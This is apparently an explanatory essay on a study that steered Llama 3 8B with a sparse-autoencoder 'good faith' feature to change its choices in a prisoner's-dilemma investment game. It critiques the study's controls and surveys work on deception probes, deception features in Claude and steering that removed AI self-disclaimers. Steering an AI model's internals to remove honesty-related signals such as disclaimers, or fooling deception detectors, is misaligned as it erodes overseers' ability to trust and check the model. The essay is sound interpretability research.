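# Steering chat models toward good faith or bad faith, and what this shows about honesty inside them

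## What does it mean to steer a model toward good faith?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. A researcher picks a direction in the model's internal space that seems to correspond to a concept, such as baseball, refusal or good faith, adds a multiple of it partway through the computation, and looks at how the output changes. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, did this with a "good faith/bad faith" direction in Llama 3 8B, a small open chat model that Meta released in 2024. The steering changed how often the model chose the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

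Such a result could mean that steering controls the model's honesty, depending on what the direction represents inside the model. The label "good faith" leaves that fairly unclear.

### From text to a choice between two words

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, often including the space before them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the standard formal description in *Steering LLMs?*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To write, the software picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again. It can either pick the most likely token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

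The model turns text into probabilities for the next word through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma-2B, one of Google's small open models, the list has 2,048 numbers. Each layer reads from a running version of this list and adds to it, and researchers call that running version the residual stream. Information moves only forward along the text, so in "The bar is made of metal" the activation at "bar" cannot yet reflect which kind of bar it is. The model predicts the next word from the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can reflect all the earlier text.

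After the final layer, the model converts that last activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens.

Suppose now that a prompt describes two investments, "project green", which is the cooperative choice, and "project blue", which is the selfish one, and that it ends with "your choice: project". The next token should be a colour. In an example that Chojnacki prints, " green" has a logit of 24.22 and a probability of 56.15%, while " blue" has 23.95 and 43.04%. Everything else in the vocabulary shares less than 1%. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides them:

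ln(p_blue / p_green) = 23.95 − 24.22 = −0.27

This quantity is the log-odds of defecting, and it is small. Raising the logit of " blue" by about 1.4 relative to the other colour's would take the defection probability from 43% to roughly 75%. Anything that raises one colour's logit relative to the other's will shift the "decision", whether it has to do with cooperation or with colours.

### Directions, and three ways to find one

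A list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Interpretability researchers mostly work from two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) summarises. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions. The second is that they represent many more concepts than they have dimensions by using almost-perpendicular directions, which are plentiful in high-dimensional spaces. If both are true, each number in the list helps represent many concepts, so we can learn little from reading one number alone.

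A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to unpack the list. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from the few that remain:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, with a strength f(x) that varies from token to token and a fixed decoder direction d. Training penalizes the network for rebuilding x badly and for using too many features. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had between about 1 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the dictionaries could miss up to 35% of it.

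An SAE isn't told which concepts to look for, so its features are named after it has learned them. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual method, which is to collect passages on which a feature is active and ask a language model (Claude, in this case) what they have in common. The good-faith feature is number 30,695 of 65,536 in an SAE for layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote its label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The label includes the phrase "good and bad faith in negotiations or agreements".

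Steering with a feature takes one line:

x′ = x + w·d

x is the activation at the chosen layer, d is the feature's decoder direction, and w is the steering strength, which can be negative. The remaining layers then compute from x′ in the ordinary way. There is no natural unit for w. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, scaled each d to length 1 and measured the average length of x at the layers they steered: about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model. They accordingly tried strengths up to 1,000 in the one and up to 10 in the other. A common variant clamps the feature, which means fixing its strength at some value α whatever the text. That works out as x′ = x + (α − f(x))·d, so the push is largest on tokens where the feature was silent.

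Large pushes have side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. This raised the model's refusal rate on one set of unsafe prompts from 58% to 96%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 36%.

A feature's label can also be wrong about what steering will do, because it describes the text that activates the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the passages that activated it most. Adding its direction at a strength of 1,000 reduced the share of the model's answers to identity questions that contained a disclaimer from 87.5% to zero. At a strength of 500, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

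A difference-of-means vector starts from the other end, with the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, define it as the average activation over texts that express a concept minus the average over texts that do not:

d = mean(x | concept present) − mean(x | concept absent)

For good faith, a researcher might collect fair and unfair replies to the same requests. The researcher chooses the label, so no one has to guess it. But the vector contains every systematic difference between the two sets of replies. If the unfair replies tend to be longer or mention money more often, the vector will include those differences too.

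A probe also needs labelled examples. It learns a vector v such that x·v, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is near 1 for one class and near 0 for the other. Probes are usually used for detection, and they can detect a class through anything that correlates with it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that deception probes built from a contrasting pair of instructions relied on spurious correlations and flagged responses that were not deceptive. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance.

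Prompting is still a better practical way to control a model than any of these methods. Wu and colleagues scored steered text from 0 to 2 for containing the target concept while staying fluent and on task. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a plain prompt scored 1.075, difference-of-means vectors 0.322 and SAE features 0.191. The SAEs scored poorly partly because the wrong features were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes, and finds that few features are both. Keeping only features with a clear effect on output raised the score to 0.546. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to help choose features and came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of retraining, but still scored below prompting. The case for steering toward good faith is therefore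 mainly scientific, because steering, unlike prompting, is an experiment on the model's internals.

### Good faith between people

The legal encyclopedia entry *Good Faith* defines the term as honesty, "a sincere intention to deal fairly with others". Under American commercial law, a merchant must show honesty in fact and also observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, according to FindLaw's *good faith*. *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* (Eisenberg, 2018) requires that the party believed the conduct was proper and that this belief has some basis in morality. All of these definitions concern one party's intention toward another rather than the truth of each separate statement.

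Suppose a woman buys a painting from a dealer and resells it, telling the new buyer that it is hers to sell. The dealer never owned it, and she had no way of knowing that. Her statement is false, but she made it in good faith. Now suppose she found out before the resale, told the buyer only that she had paid the dealer in full, and showed the receipt. What she said is true, but she acted in bad faith because she was trying to make the buyer believe the painting was hers to sell, which she knew was false.

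CALI's *CON26P Good Faith*, a lesson for law students, describes a buyer who says "I won't pay a penny more than $5,000" but would happily pay twice that. This could be seen as dishonesty or as ordinary haggling. American contract law has mostly avoided the question by requiring good faith in carrying out a contract but not in negotiating one. (Labour law is stricter and requires unions and employers to bargain in good faith.) Bad faith is similarly hard to identify in games. A player who picks "blue" when both sides know the payoffs and nobody has promised anything is being selfish but has deceived no one.

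### Four things the direction might track

The direction may simply track the phrase itself. Neuronpedia lists the tokens whose logits feature 30,695 pushes up and down the most. Researchers get such a list with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits directly to the feature's direction and skips the layers in between. Near the top are " taste", " standing", " faith", " conscience" and " stead". At the bottom are " Good", " Goodman" and " goodness". The raised words all complete set phrases beginning with "good", and a text that has just used "good" seldom repeats it immediately. The feature is also active on only 0.008% of tokens, or about one in 12,500. Arad and colleagues found a similar feature for the word "primary". When they steered hard with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The list for the good-faith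 feature is only a hint, because the logit lens skips the later layers, but it suggests a possibility that the feature's label does not.

The direction might instead track bad faith as a topic, however it is worded, including sham negotiations, stalling insurers and promises that nobody meant to keep. Chojnacki reports that the feature is active in both business and religious writing, which fits a topic but also fits a phrase that both kinds of writing use. A topic direction would not favour either good or bad faith, and the label covers both, so it doesn't indicate which one a positive w should favour. A model can also represent a vice in detail without having it. Templeton and colleagues make this point about the deception features they found in Claude, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

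The direction could also represent a judgement that the user is acting in bad faith. Adding it might then make the model guarded or make it refuse. In a game, it might make the model defect first to avoid being betrayed. That looks like selfishness, but a fair-minded player who distrusted their partner would do the same.

The last possibility, and the reason people care about the experiment, is that the direction governs the model's own disposition to deal unfairly. This is much harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, which excludes mistakes and false statements made with no intent to deceive. They also doubt that role-play counts, since a model told to play a swindler may simply be following instructions.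 They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be planning to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to tell which. For a language model, the equivalent evidence is behaviour that changes with what the other party believes or could find out.

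Ordinary conversations can pull the four apart:

| Situation | Phrase | Topic | User in bad faith | Model unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes: "My insurer is stalling my claim in bad faith. What can I do?" The model gives sound advice. | yes | yes | no | no |
| A user wants a letter telling the landlord that a working boiler is broken, to get out of paying rent. The model declines. | no | yes | yes | no |
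| A user asks a coin dealer's chatbot what a rare coin is worth. The model replies, truthfully, that most coins from that year sell for a few dollars. | no | no | no | yes |

A direction that tracked the model's own unfairness would have to be active in the coin dealer's case, where nobody mentions good or bad faith. When a language model writes a label from a feature's top passages, it will rely mostly on text like the insurance question, where the phrase and the topic appear together.

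## What did the good-faith experiment do and find?

In the experiment, published in May 2025, Chojnacki steered small open models with one feature at a time and measured how this changed the probability of picking the selfish investment. With the good-faith feature in Llama 3 8B, that probability averaged 47% at one end of the steering range and 75% at the other. The change is substantial, but some features unrelated to fairness had a larger effect.

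### The investment game

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, wrote the game for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Chojnacki took it over almost word for word. Two partners each pick a project before learning what the other has picked:

| | Partner picks green | Partner picks blue |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick green** | you $5, partner $5 | you $0, partner $7 |
| **You pick blue** | you $7, partner $0 | you $3, partner $3 |

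The prompt never calls green cooperation or blue defection.

If the partner picks green with probability q, blue earns 7q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 4q dollars on average and green earns 5q. Blue earns 3 − q dollars more, which is between $2 and $3 whatever the partner does, so a player who only wants money should pick blue in a single round. Over repeated rounds, green can pay off, but only if picking it now makes the partner more likely to pick it later. Two players who stick to green earn $5 each per round, compared with an average of $3.50 if they take turns exploiting each other and $3 if they both always pick blue.

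The short prompt for the Gemma and Llama models gives the payoffs, a record of the earlier rounds and the start of the model's own next entry, "your choice: project". It leaves out the number of rounds remaining and Phelps and Russell's details about the partner being another person who is waiting in the next room. It also includes the statement that "the object is to earn as much money as possible", so a model that picks blue is arguably just following instructions. Chojnacki sometimes calls the defection rate a "deception probability" when describing the preliminary runs, although picking blue doesn't deceive anyone.

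### Why use all 64 histories?

Chojnacki first had a larger open model, Mixtral, play whole games against an opponent that defected at random. With the same prompt and an opponent that always cooperated, Mixtral defected about 20% of the time in some games and about 80% in others. These differences came from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Raising it from 0 to just 0.1 could move the defection rate from about 10% to about 90%. Later choices build on the history of earlier ones, so one chance choice at the start can determine how the rest of the game goes.

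Measuring a modest steering effect by playing games like these would take a great many runs, so in the main experiments Chojnacki wrote the first three rounds into the prompt instead. Each round has four possible outcomes, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. Chojnacki read off the probability of " blue" in the fourth round for each history and averaged the 64 probabilities. This involves no random draws, so any change in the average when the direction is added comes from the steering.

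The average is harder to interpret as a measure of how cooperative the model is, because it counts every history equally and the partner has defected at least once in 56 of the 64. A tit-for-tat player, who copies the partner's last move, would defect in half of the histories. A player who cooperates until the partner's first defection and never again would defect in 56 of them, or 87.5%. Yet both would cooperate with a cooperative partner.

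Without steering, Llama 3 defects about 70% of the time on this measure, which falls between those two players. That figure alone doesn't show that the model is selfish, and a fall to 47% wouldn't show that it had become generous. It might have become more forgiving, begun to copy its partner, or stopped using the history, since choosing at random would also give an average of 50%. A single average can't distinguish these explanations, but splitting the 64 results by the partner's last move would help.

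### Models, features and strengths

The main experiments used Gemma-2B, its successor Gemma 2 2B, and Llama 3 8B. Only the Llama model is instruction-tuned, meaning that its developer trained it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. The two Gemma models are base models, which have learned only to continue text, so their "choices" are guesses about how a written record continues. The Llama model is also completing a record here, because the prompt breaks off mid-line.

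The dictionaries also differ in origin and quality. Han (2024), in *llama-3-8b-it-res*, trained the Llama dictionary on the instruction-tuned model using 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so its features come from articles and forum posts rather than conversations or games. The Gemma-2B dictionaries come from *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, whose notes describe the release as "quick and dirty" and probably under-trained. At layer 12, replacing the model's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raises its average prediction loss from 2.56 to 2.96. Steering doesn't introduce this reconstruction error, because it adds a direction to the real activations, but the error is a reason to interpret the features cautiously.

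To narrow down the candidates, Chojnacki looked for features that were active on the game prompt. Gemma-2B had 2,339, about one in seven of the 16,384 in the dictionary. A typical token activates only about 50 features, so this total must combine features from many tokens. Most of the 2,339 presumably concern ordinary things such as money, numbering and punctuation.

The filter makes sense, because a feature that is inactive on the prompt plays no part in how the model normally processes the game. But it is fairly loose, because a feature can be weakly active on one word and have no influence on the decision. Steering also adds the same vector whether or not the feature was active, usually in a much larger amount than the prompt would produce.

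Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the model incoherent if it is too strong. Chojnacki used strengths at which " green" and " blue" together kept nearly all of the probability. At those strengths, any probability that " blue" loses must go to " green", so a fall in defection can't be a side effect of the model producing nonsense words.

This check is useful but easy to pass. The prompt repeats both colours throughout, and the model answers right after "your choice: project", so even a badly disrupted model might produce a colour. Steering can damage a model's general abilities, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they steered refusal, and such damage could go unnoticed here.

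### The result for good faith

According to the main text, adding feature 30,695 brings the average defection probability to 47%, and subtracting it brings the average to 75%. The abstract reports that steering with the feature lowers defection by 28 percentage points, which is the difference between adding and subtracting it. Without steering, the average is about 70%, so adding the feature lowers defection by about 23 points and subtracting it raises defection by about 5. The 23-point drop is therefore the effect to expect from using the feature to make a model more cooperative.

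Another reason to prefer the unsteered model as the comparison is that subtracting the direction may not produce bad faith, or anything else we have a name for. Neuronpedia lists the dictionary's activation function as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a text can never contain a negative amount of this feature. Subtracting the direction first removes whatever amount was there, then pushes the model further, probably into activations that ordinary text seldom produces.

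The appendix reverses the two figures. In both its table and the accompanying list, defection is 75% when the feature is added and 47% when it is subtracted. The figures for a "trust" feature are also swapped between the main text and the appendix, so someone may have mixed up the signs. The rest of this section follows the main text and the abstract, which agree, but only rerunning the experiment would show which version is correct.

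The sign of the effect matters because Chojnacki cites its match with intuition as support for the feature, saying it "aligns with our intuition". The appendix repeats that remark directly after the reversed figures. The match is not evidence, because the label covers both good and bad faith and either result can be made to fit it.

#### The same result in log-odds

Percentages can be misleading when one compares effects, because the same push moves a probability further near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Log-odds avoid this:

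- subtracted: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10
- unsteered: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85
- added: ln(0.47 / 0.53) = −0.12

The full shift is 1.10 − (−0.12), or about 1.2. The odds of defecting go from 3 to 1 to slightly below even. Adding the direction accounts for about 1.0 of the shift, and subtracting it for only 0.25. These would be about the same if the model responded linearly and the steering strengths were equal in both directions. The appendix table does not list the strengths, so it is hard to say why they differ.

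The figure of 1.2 is approximate because it comes from averages over 64 histories, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Suppose that, with the feature subtracted, the model defected with a probability of 98% in half of the histories and 52% in the other half, for an average of 75%. If adding the feature instead lowered the log-odds by 2.25 in every history, the probabilities would fall to 84% and 10%, for an average of 47%. These averages match the reported ones, but the shift within each history is almost twice 1.2.

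The whole steering range for good faith seems to have about as large an effect as one sentence of character description, judging by Phelps and Russell's results. They opened the prompt with a sentence describing a persona, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", and counted how often GPT-3.5 cooperated over six rounds. It cooperated 67% of the time with altruistic personas and 34% with competitive ones, a difference of 33 percentage points, or about 1.4 in log-odds. The comparison is loose because the model and the averaging are different.

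### How the other features compare

The appendix table has nine rows, listed here by the size of the gap between adding and subtracting. The shifts in log-odds are calculated as above. For trust and good faith, the signs are those given in the main text.

| Feature | Model | Added | Subtracted | Gap in points | Shift in log-odds | Single meaning, according to Chojnacki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
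| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% | 76 | 4.6 | yes |
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% | 72 | 4.2 | yes |
| Blue | Llama 3 8B | 81% | 27% | 54 | 2.4 | yes |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% | 53 | 3.3 | yes |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 84% | 50 | 2.3 | yes |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% | 47 | 2.1 | no |
| Change | Gemma-2B | 47% | 84% | 37 | 1.8 | no |
| Good/bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 47% | 75% | 28 | 1.2 | yes |
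| Trust | Gemma-2B | 47% | 50% | 3 | 0.1 | yes |

(For blue in Gemma-2B, the table has 0.04 and the accompanying text has 0.04%. The 4% here follows the table.)

Chojnacki presents the green feature as a sanity test. Pushing the model toward green should make the word " green" more likely, and it does. But the colour features show how far the "decision" can move when the model's attitude to its partner hasn't changed. In Gemma-2B, they moved it by more than 70 percentage points. The good-faith feature moved it by 28, and only the trust feature moved it less. Even within Llama 3, which is the fairer comparison, the blue and environment features each moved it nearly twice as far as good faith did.

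The environment feature is the result that least fits a moral reading of the table. Nothing in the game concerns the environment, except perhaps through the everyday association with the colour green. Chojnacki nevertheless found such a feature in both the Gemma and Llama families, and subtracting it from Llama 3 raised defection to 95%. In log-odds, its effect in that model is larger than that of the feature for the word "blue". Evidently, a feature with a clear label and a single meaning can have a large effect on cooperation even if that meaning is unrelated to cooperation.

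Of the features that sound moral, the sacrifice feature had the largest effect. It responds to words about sacrifice, hope and victims, and to sentences that oppose violence. Chojnacki describes the model as "much more vindictive" when the feature is subtracted. But a vindictive model would retaliate, so defection should rise mostly in histories where the partner has just defected, and an average over all the histories can't show whether it did. Adding the change feature lowered the average defection rate, but cooperation did not rise in every history.

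Steering the trust feature hardly changed the choice, although, as Chojnacki notes, people would expect trust to govern this game. The feature was not active on the prompt, so Gemma-2B may not process the game in terms of trust. It may also be what Arad and colleagues call an input feature, which detects mentions of trust but has little influence on what the model writes. Either way, the near-zero result shows that steering at these strengths doesn't automatically change the choice. It is the closest thing in the table to a negative control, but it is only one feature, in a different model from the one used in the good-faith experiment.

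The appendix also charts how strongly an "abuse" feature in Llama 3 responds to different texts. Chojnacki classes the feature as having several meanings. The table gives no figure for its effect on defection, or for the effect of "debt", which Chojnacki mentions as an abstract idea that affects the choice.

### The case for a single meaning

Chojnacki calls the good-faith feature perhaps the most promising one found for AI alignment, arguing that it has one meaning, that this meaning matters to human values, and that its effect is substantial and nearly monotonic. As the steering strength increases, the defection probability almost always moves in the same direction.

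The evidence that the feature has a single meaning is a list of the tokens on which it is most active and a histogram of its strengths over a large sample of text. When a feature has one meaning, the histogram often has a second hump at high strengths, separate from the many weak responses. The texts in that hump clearly contain what the feature detects. A feature with several meanings usually has no such hump, and its counts fall smoothly as strength increases. According to Chojnacki, the good-faith feature passes this test.

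But the histogram only covers texts that activate the feature. A feature that detects the fixed phrase "good faith" would probably have a second hump too, because a text either contains the phrase or doesn't. So the test can support the claim that the feature has one meaning without showing which meaning it is. The table also gives little reason to think that having a single meaning predicts what steering will do, since Chojnacki classifies both the feature with the largest effect (76 points) and the one with the smallest (3 points) as having one meaning.

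Chojnacki sensibly prefers such features because pushing a model along a direction with several meanings might introduce a concept that nobody intended, and in a real deployment people might notice too late. But using such features only helps if adding a feature produces in the output what the feature detects in the input. This isn't safe to assume, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that adding a disclaimer feature removed disclaimers.

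The nearly monotonic effect sounds like stronger evidence, since a steady response to an increasing dose often suggests a real cause. The steering certainly is a cause. What is in doubt is whether the meaning of the feature has anything to do with it. For small strengths, the response of almost any smooth system is close to a straight line:

log-odds(w) ≈ log-odds(0) + w·s

Here w is the steering strength and s is a slope that depends on the direction and the prompt. A straight line is always monotonic, so even a random direction would usually pass this test at modest strengths. Running random directions through the same 64 prompts would show how far the approximation holds at the strengths Chojnacki used.

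A slope with the same sign in every history would be more impressive, because the direction would then favour one option regardless of what had happened before. The change feature's slope did not have the same sign in every history. However, the 64 prompts have the same payoffs and labels, and differ only in which colours fill the record of earlier rounds, so a constant push toward one of the two colour words would also give the same sign in every history.

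From the nearly monotonic effect, Chojnacki infers that the model "internally associates one of the choices" with good faith and the other with bad faith. This is possible, but the data directly show only that, at layer 25, this direction changes the log-odds between " green" and " blue" after this particular prompt. Establishing an association with good faith requires ruling out other ways the direction could favour a colour.

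Chojnacki also suggests, as a hypothesis, that steering with the feature may generalise beyond the game, and that the general approach might extend to devices and robots. The paper describes the steering method as independent of the game and the prompt, which is true in the sense that one can add the same vector to the activations for any text. But results from one game with one set of labels cannot show whether adding it would make a model behave more fairly elsewhere.

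### Which controls are there?

The experiment has some good controls, and several important ones are missing.

| Check | Reported? |
|---|---|
| All 64 three-round histories | yes |
| The two colours keep nearly all the probability | yes |
| Features for the colours themselves | yes |
| A range of strengths for each history | yes |
| More than one model | yes, but not for good faith |
| Colours swapped, so that blue is cooperative | no |
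| Other labels, such as numbers | no |
| The selfish option described first | no |
| Random directions of the same length | no |

Phelps and Russell had already built the checks on wording into their version of the game, because language models are known to be sensitive to details that don't affect a prompt's meaning. They created 450 simulated participants by combining 15 opening lines, most of them personas, with random choices about the rest of the prompt. The projects could be called green and blue, One and Two, or 1 and 2. The labels could be swapped, and either option could come first. They also varied the capitalization, the partner's pronoun and whether the model had to explain its choice.

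Their statistical analysis suggests how much such details matter. Among participants in the same group, such as the altruistic one, the tendency to cooperate had a standard deviation of about 1.0 in log-odds. Some of that variation comes from the exact wording of the persona, and the rest from labels, order and other incidental choices. The full effect of the good-faith feature was only slightly larger, at 1.2. This much variation is a good reason to test more than one version of the prompt, although their analysis used GPT-3.5 rather than Llama 3, and wording can change a model's starting point without changing the effect of steering. Swapping the colours is the most important change to test, because it would show whether the feature pushes the model toward cooperating or toward the word "green".

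The experiment also lacks random directions for comparison. The table lists features that Chojnacki found notable, so it doesn't show what a typical feature does. As a made-up example, suppose the effects of the 2,339 active features in Gemma-2B followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. About 38 of them would then have an effect of at least 1.2 in either direction, and it wouldn't be surprising if one or two of those had labels that sounded relevant to fairness. To judge whether 1.2 is unusual, one would need to know the real spread. A few hundred random directions or randomly chosen features would give a decent estimate of it.

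These checks would all be easy to run. The model and the dictionary are public, the prompt is only a few lines long, and testing one direction at one strength takes 64 runs of the model, each producing a single word.

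## Could the words alone explain the result?

The words alone could explain some of the result, and perhaps all of it. The good-faith direction could favour " green" over " blue" in several ways that don't depend on a concept of good faith, and most of them are easy to test.

### A direct push on the colours

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 25 is still present after the last of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, along with whatever the later layers have added in response to it. To compute each token's logit, the model rescales the total and takes its dot product with the token's output vector u, a fixed list of numbers. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.)

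The log-odds of defecting are the logit of " blue" minus the logit of " green", so the part of the shift that comes straight from the added vector is

direct shift = (w / r) · (d·v), where v = g∘(u_blue − u_green)

As before, w is the steering strength and d is the decoder direction. r is the overall size of the final activation, and g is a fixed list of weights that the model applies entry by entry (∘) when it rescales the activation. A positive d·v favours blue and a negative one favours green. d and v come from public files, and running the model once gives r.

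Suppose, with invented numbers, that d·v is −0.05 and w/r is 12. The direct shift is then −0.6. Adding the good-faith feature lowered the log-odds of defecting by about 1.0, so the direct shift would account for about 60% of the effect, and the later layers' response to the vector would account for the rest.

Almost any direction will push slightly toward one colour. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the dot product of v with a random direction of length 1 averages zero, with a standard deviation of |v|/64. If d·v for the good-faith feature is several times larger than this standard deviation, the feature has a built-in push toward one colour. If it is smaller, the direct push is no greater than expected from a random direction, although a high steering strength could still make it matter.

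Neuronpedia lists the tokens that the feature raises and lowers most, using essentially the same calculation, which Arad and colleagues write out for a general feature. But the list shows only the two extremes of a very large vocabulary. Both colours could be missing from it and still be far enough apart to decide a choice that was already nearly even.

A researcher could also block the direct push and see whether the effect survives. One way is to remove the part of d that lies along v and steer with what is left:

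d′ = d − (d·v / |v|²)·v

Another option is to add the vector only to the tokens that describe the payoffs and the earlier rounds, and not to the last token. The vector could then affect the colours' logits only through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

A small direct shift wouldn't settle the question, because the later layers might still turn the vector into a colour preference. The J-lens, which *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* discusses, accounts for those layers by multiplying a direction by the Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how they transform a small change, and then converting the result into logits. For a single prompt, one can instead compute the exact slope of the log-odds along d. Comparing that slope with its direct part shows how much of the effect passes through later computation, but not whether that computation concerns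 fairness or colours.

### What "green" brings with it

Besides naming a colour, "green" suggests permission, safety and, above all, the environment. That may be why the environment feature had such a large effect in both model families. The prompt is about "investment projects", one of them "project green", and green investment is an ordinary term for putting money into environmental projects. The feature may therefore make " green" a more natural way to continue the text, and cooperation may rise only because Chojnacki gave that name to the cooperative project. If so, adding the environment feature when blue is the cooperative project should make the model more selfish.

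A similar but vaguer association might help explain the good-faith result. People give a plan the green light when they approve of it, so a direction that makes text more approving could favour " green" over " blue" even if it had nothing to do with how to treat a partner. This is more speculative than the environmental explanation. A simple check would be to steer with features for praise or approval in unrelated settings, such as restaurant reviews.

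### Good faith or bad?

The feature is active on both "good faith" and "bad faith", and its activation is a single number. If that number is 6 for both "they negotiated in good faith" and "they negotiated in bad faith", you can't tell from it which sentence the model has read. The difference must lie elsewhere in the model's activations, and adding more of this feature adds what the sentences have in common.

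It isn't obvious why that common part should make a model more cooperative. A push on the colour words would be a simple explanation. Alternatively, the topic could matter. Texts that mention good or bad faith, such as contracts, court rulings and advice on negotiating, mostly assume that people ought to deal fairly, so a model that responds as if it were continuing such a text might choose the fairer option. The effect would then come from the meaning of the topic rather than from a switch between good faith and bad.

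A difference-of-means vector between good-faith and bad-faith texts could capture such a switch, but the texts should avoid the words "good" and "bad", or the result will largely be a direction for those two words. "She signed the lease and meant to pay every month" and "she signed the lease and never meant to pay" would be a reasonable pair. (The second contains "never", so other pairs would have to put the negative word on the honest side.)

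### Filters that favour words

Chojnacki's requirement that a feature be active on the game prompt favours features tied to words that the prompt repeats, such as "green", "blue", "project" and "partner". Many features also meet it by chance. A feature that is active on one token in 12,500, as the good-faith one is, would be active somewhere in a 200-token prompt about 1.6% of the time, if the prompt were like ordinary text. If all 65,536 features in the dictionary were that rare, about a thousand would meet the requirement on any given prompt.

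It would therefore help to know which token, if any, activates the feature. Activation at the sentence about earning $7 while the partner gets nothing would suggest that the feature responds to something about the bargain, while activation wherever the word "partner" appears would suggest a link to business vocabulary.

The requirement that the two colours keep nearly all the probability similarly favours features that act on the colour words themselves, since these would meet it especially easily. Slightly steering some unrelated features was enough to make the model answer with a word from outside the game, which Chojnacki takes as a clue to which features matter for the decision.

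### Swapping the colours

If blue were the cooperative project and the vector and strength stayed the same, steering toward the word " green" would increase defection, but steering toward cooperation would still reduce it.

Let A be the part of the effect that follows the action and W the part that follows the word, both measured as changes in the log-odds of cooperating under the original labels. If the two parts simply add up, then:

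- original labels: A + W
- swapped labels: A − W

A is half the sum of the two measurements, and W is half the difference. The first column below uses the approximate effect of adding the good-faith feature, and the other columns use invented outcomes.

| Original labels | Swapped labels | Follows the action (A) | Follows the word (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
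| +1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The published result is the same in all four rows. In the second row, the original experiment overstates the effect on cooperation by two thirds. In the last, there is no effect on cooperation, and the feature only pushes the model toward a colour.

The 64 histories suit this design because swapping the colours in all of them produces the same 64 in a different order. The two versions therefore contain the same records of earlier rounds and differ only in their payoff sentences. Each version needs its own unsteered baseline, because the swap may change the model's choices even without steering.

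The same method works for the order of the options. In the original prompt, the first payoff sentence describes mutual cooperation, so part of the effect might be a push toward whichever project comes first. Combining two colour assignments with two orders gives four versions, and averaging the effect over all four cancels the influence of both colour and order.

More neutral labels, such as Phelps and Russell's One and Two, are a useful second step. They rule out a direct push on " green" and " blue" and any association with the environment. But no label is completely neutral. "One" suggests first place, and an "A" is a good grade, so these labels need swapping too. Several pairs, including a few made-up names, would be better than one.

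If the effect disappeared with made-up names, it may have depended on the colours, or an 8-billion-parameter model may have lost track of which made-up name went with which payoff. The model's unsteered choices would help distinguish these explanations. If those choices still depend on what the partner did in earlier rounds, the model is at least following the game.

The calculation assumes that the two parts add up in log-odds, which is only approximately true and becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. A large A also would not by itself show that the direction concerns good faith. The cooperative option has the smaller top prize and risks earning nothing, so a direction for modesty or for carelessness about money could produce the same A.

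### Random directions, unrelated features and paraphrases

Swapping the labels controls for the colours but doesn't show whether the good-faith direction is special. Testing that requires comparing it with other directions.

| Control | What it could rule out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length and strength | The effect comes from disturbing the model by that amount |
| Unrelated features from the same dictionary, such as one for tennis | The effect is typical of SAE features in this layer |
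| Features for praise or approval | The effect comes from a favourable tone |
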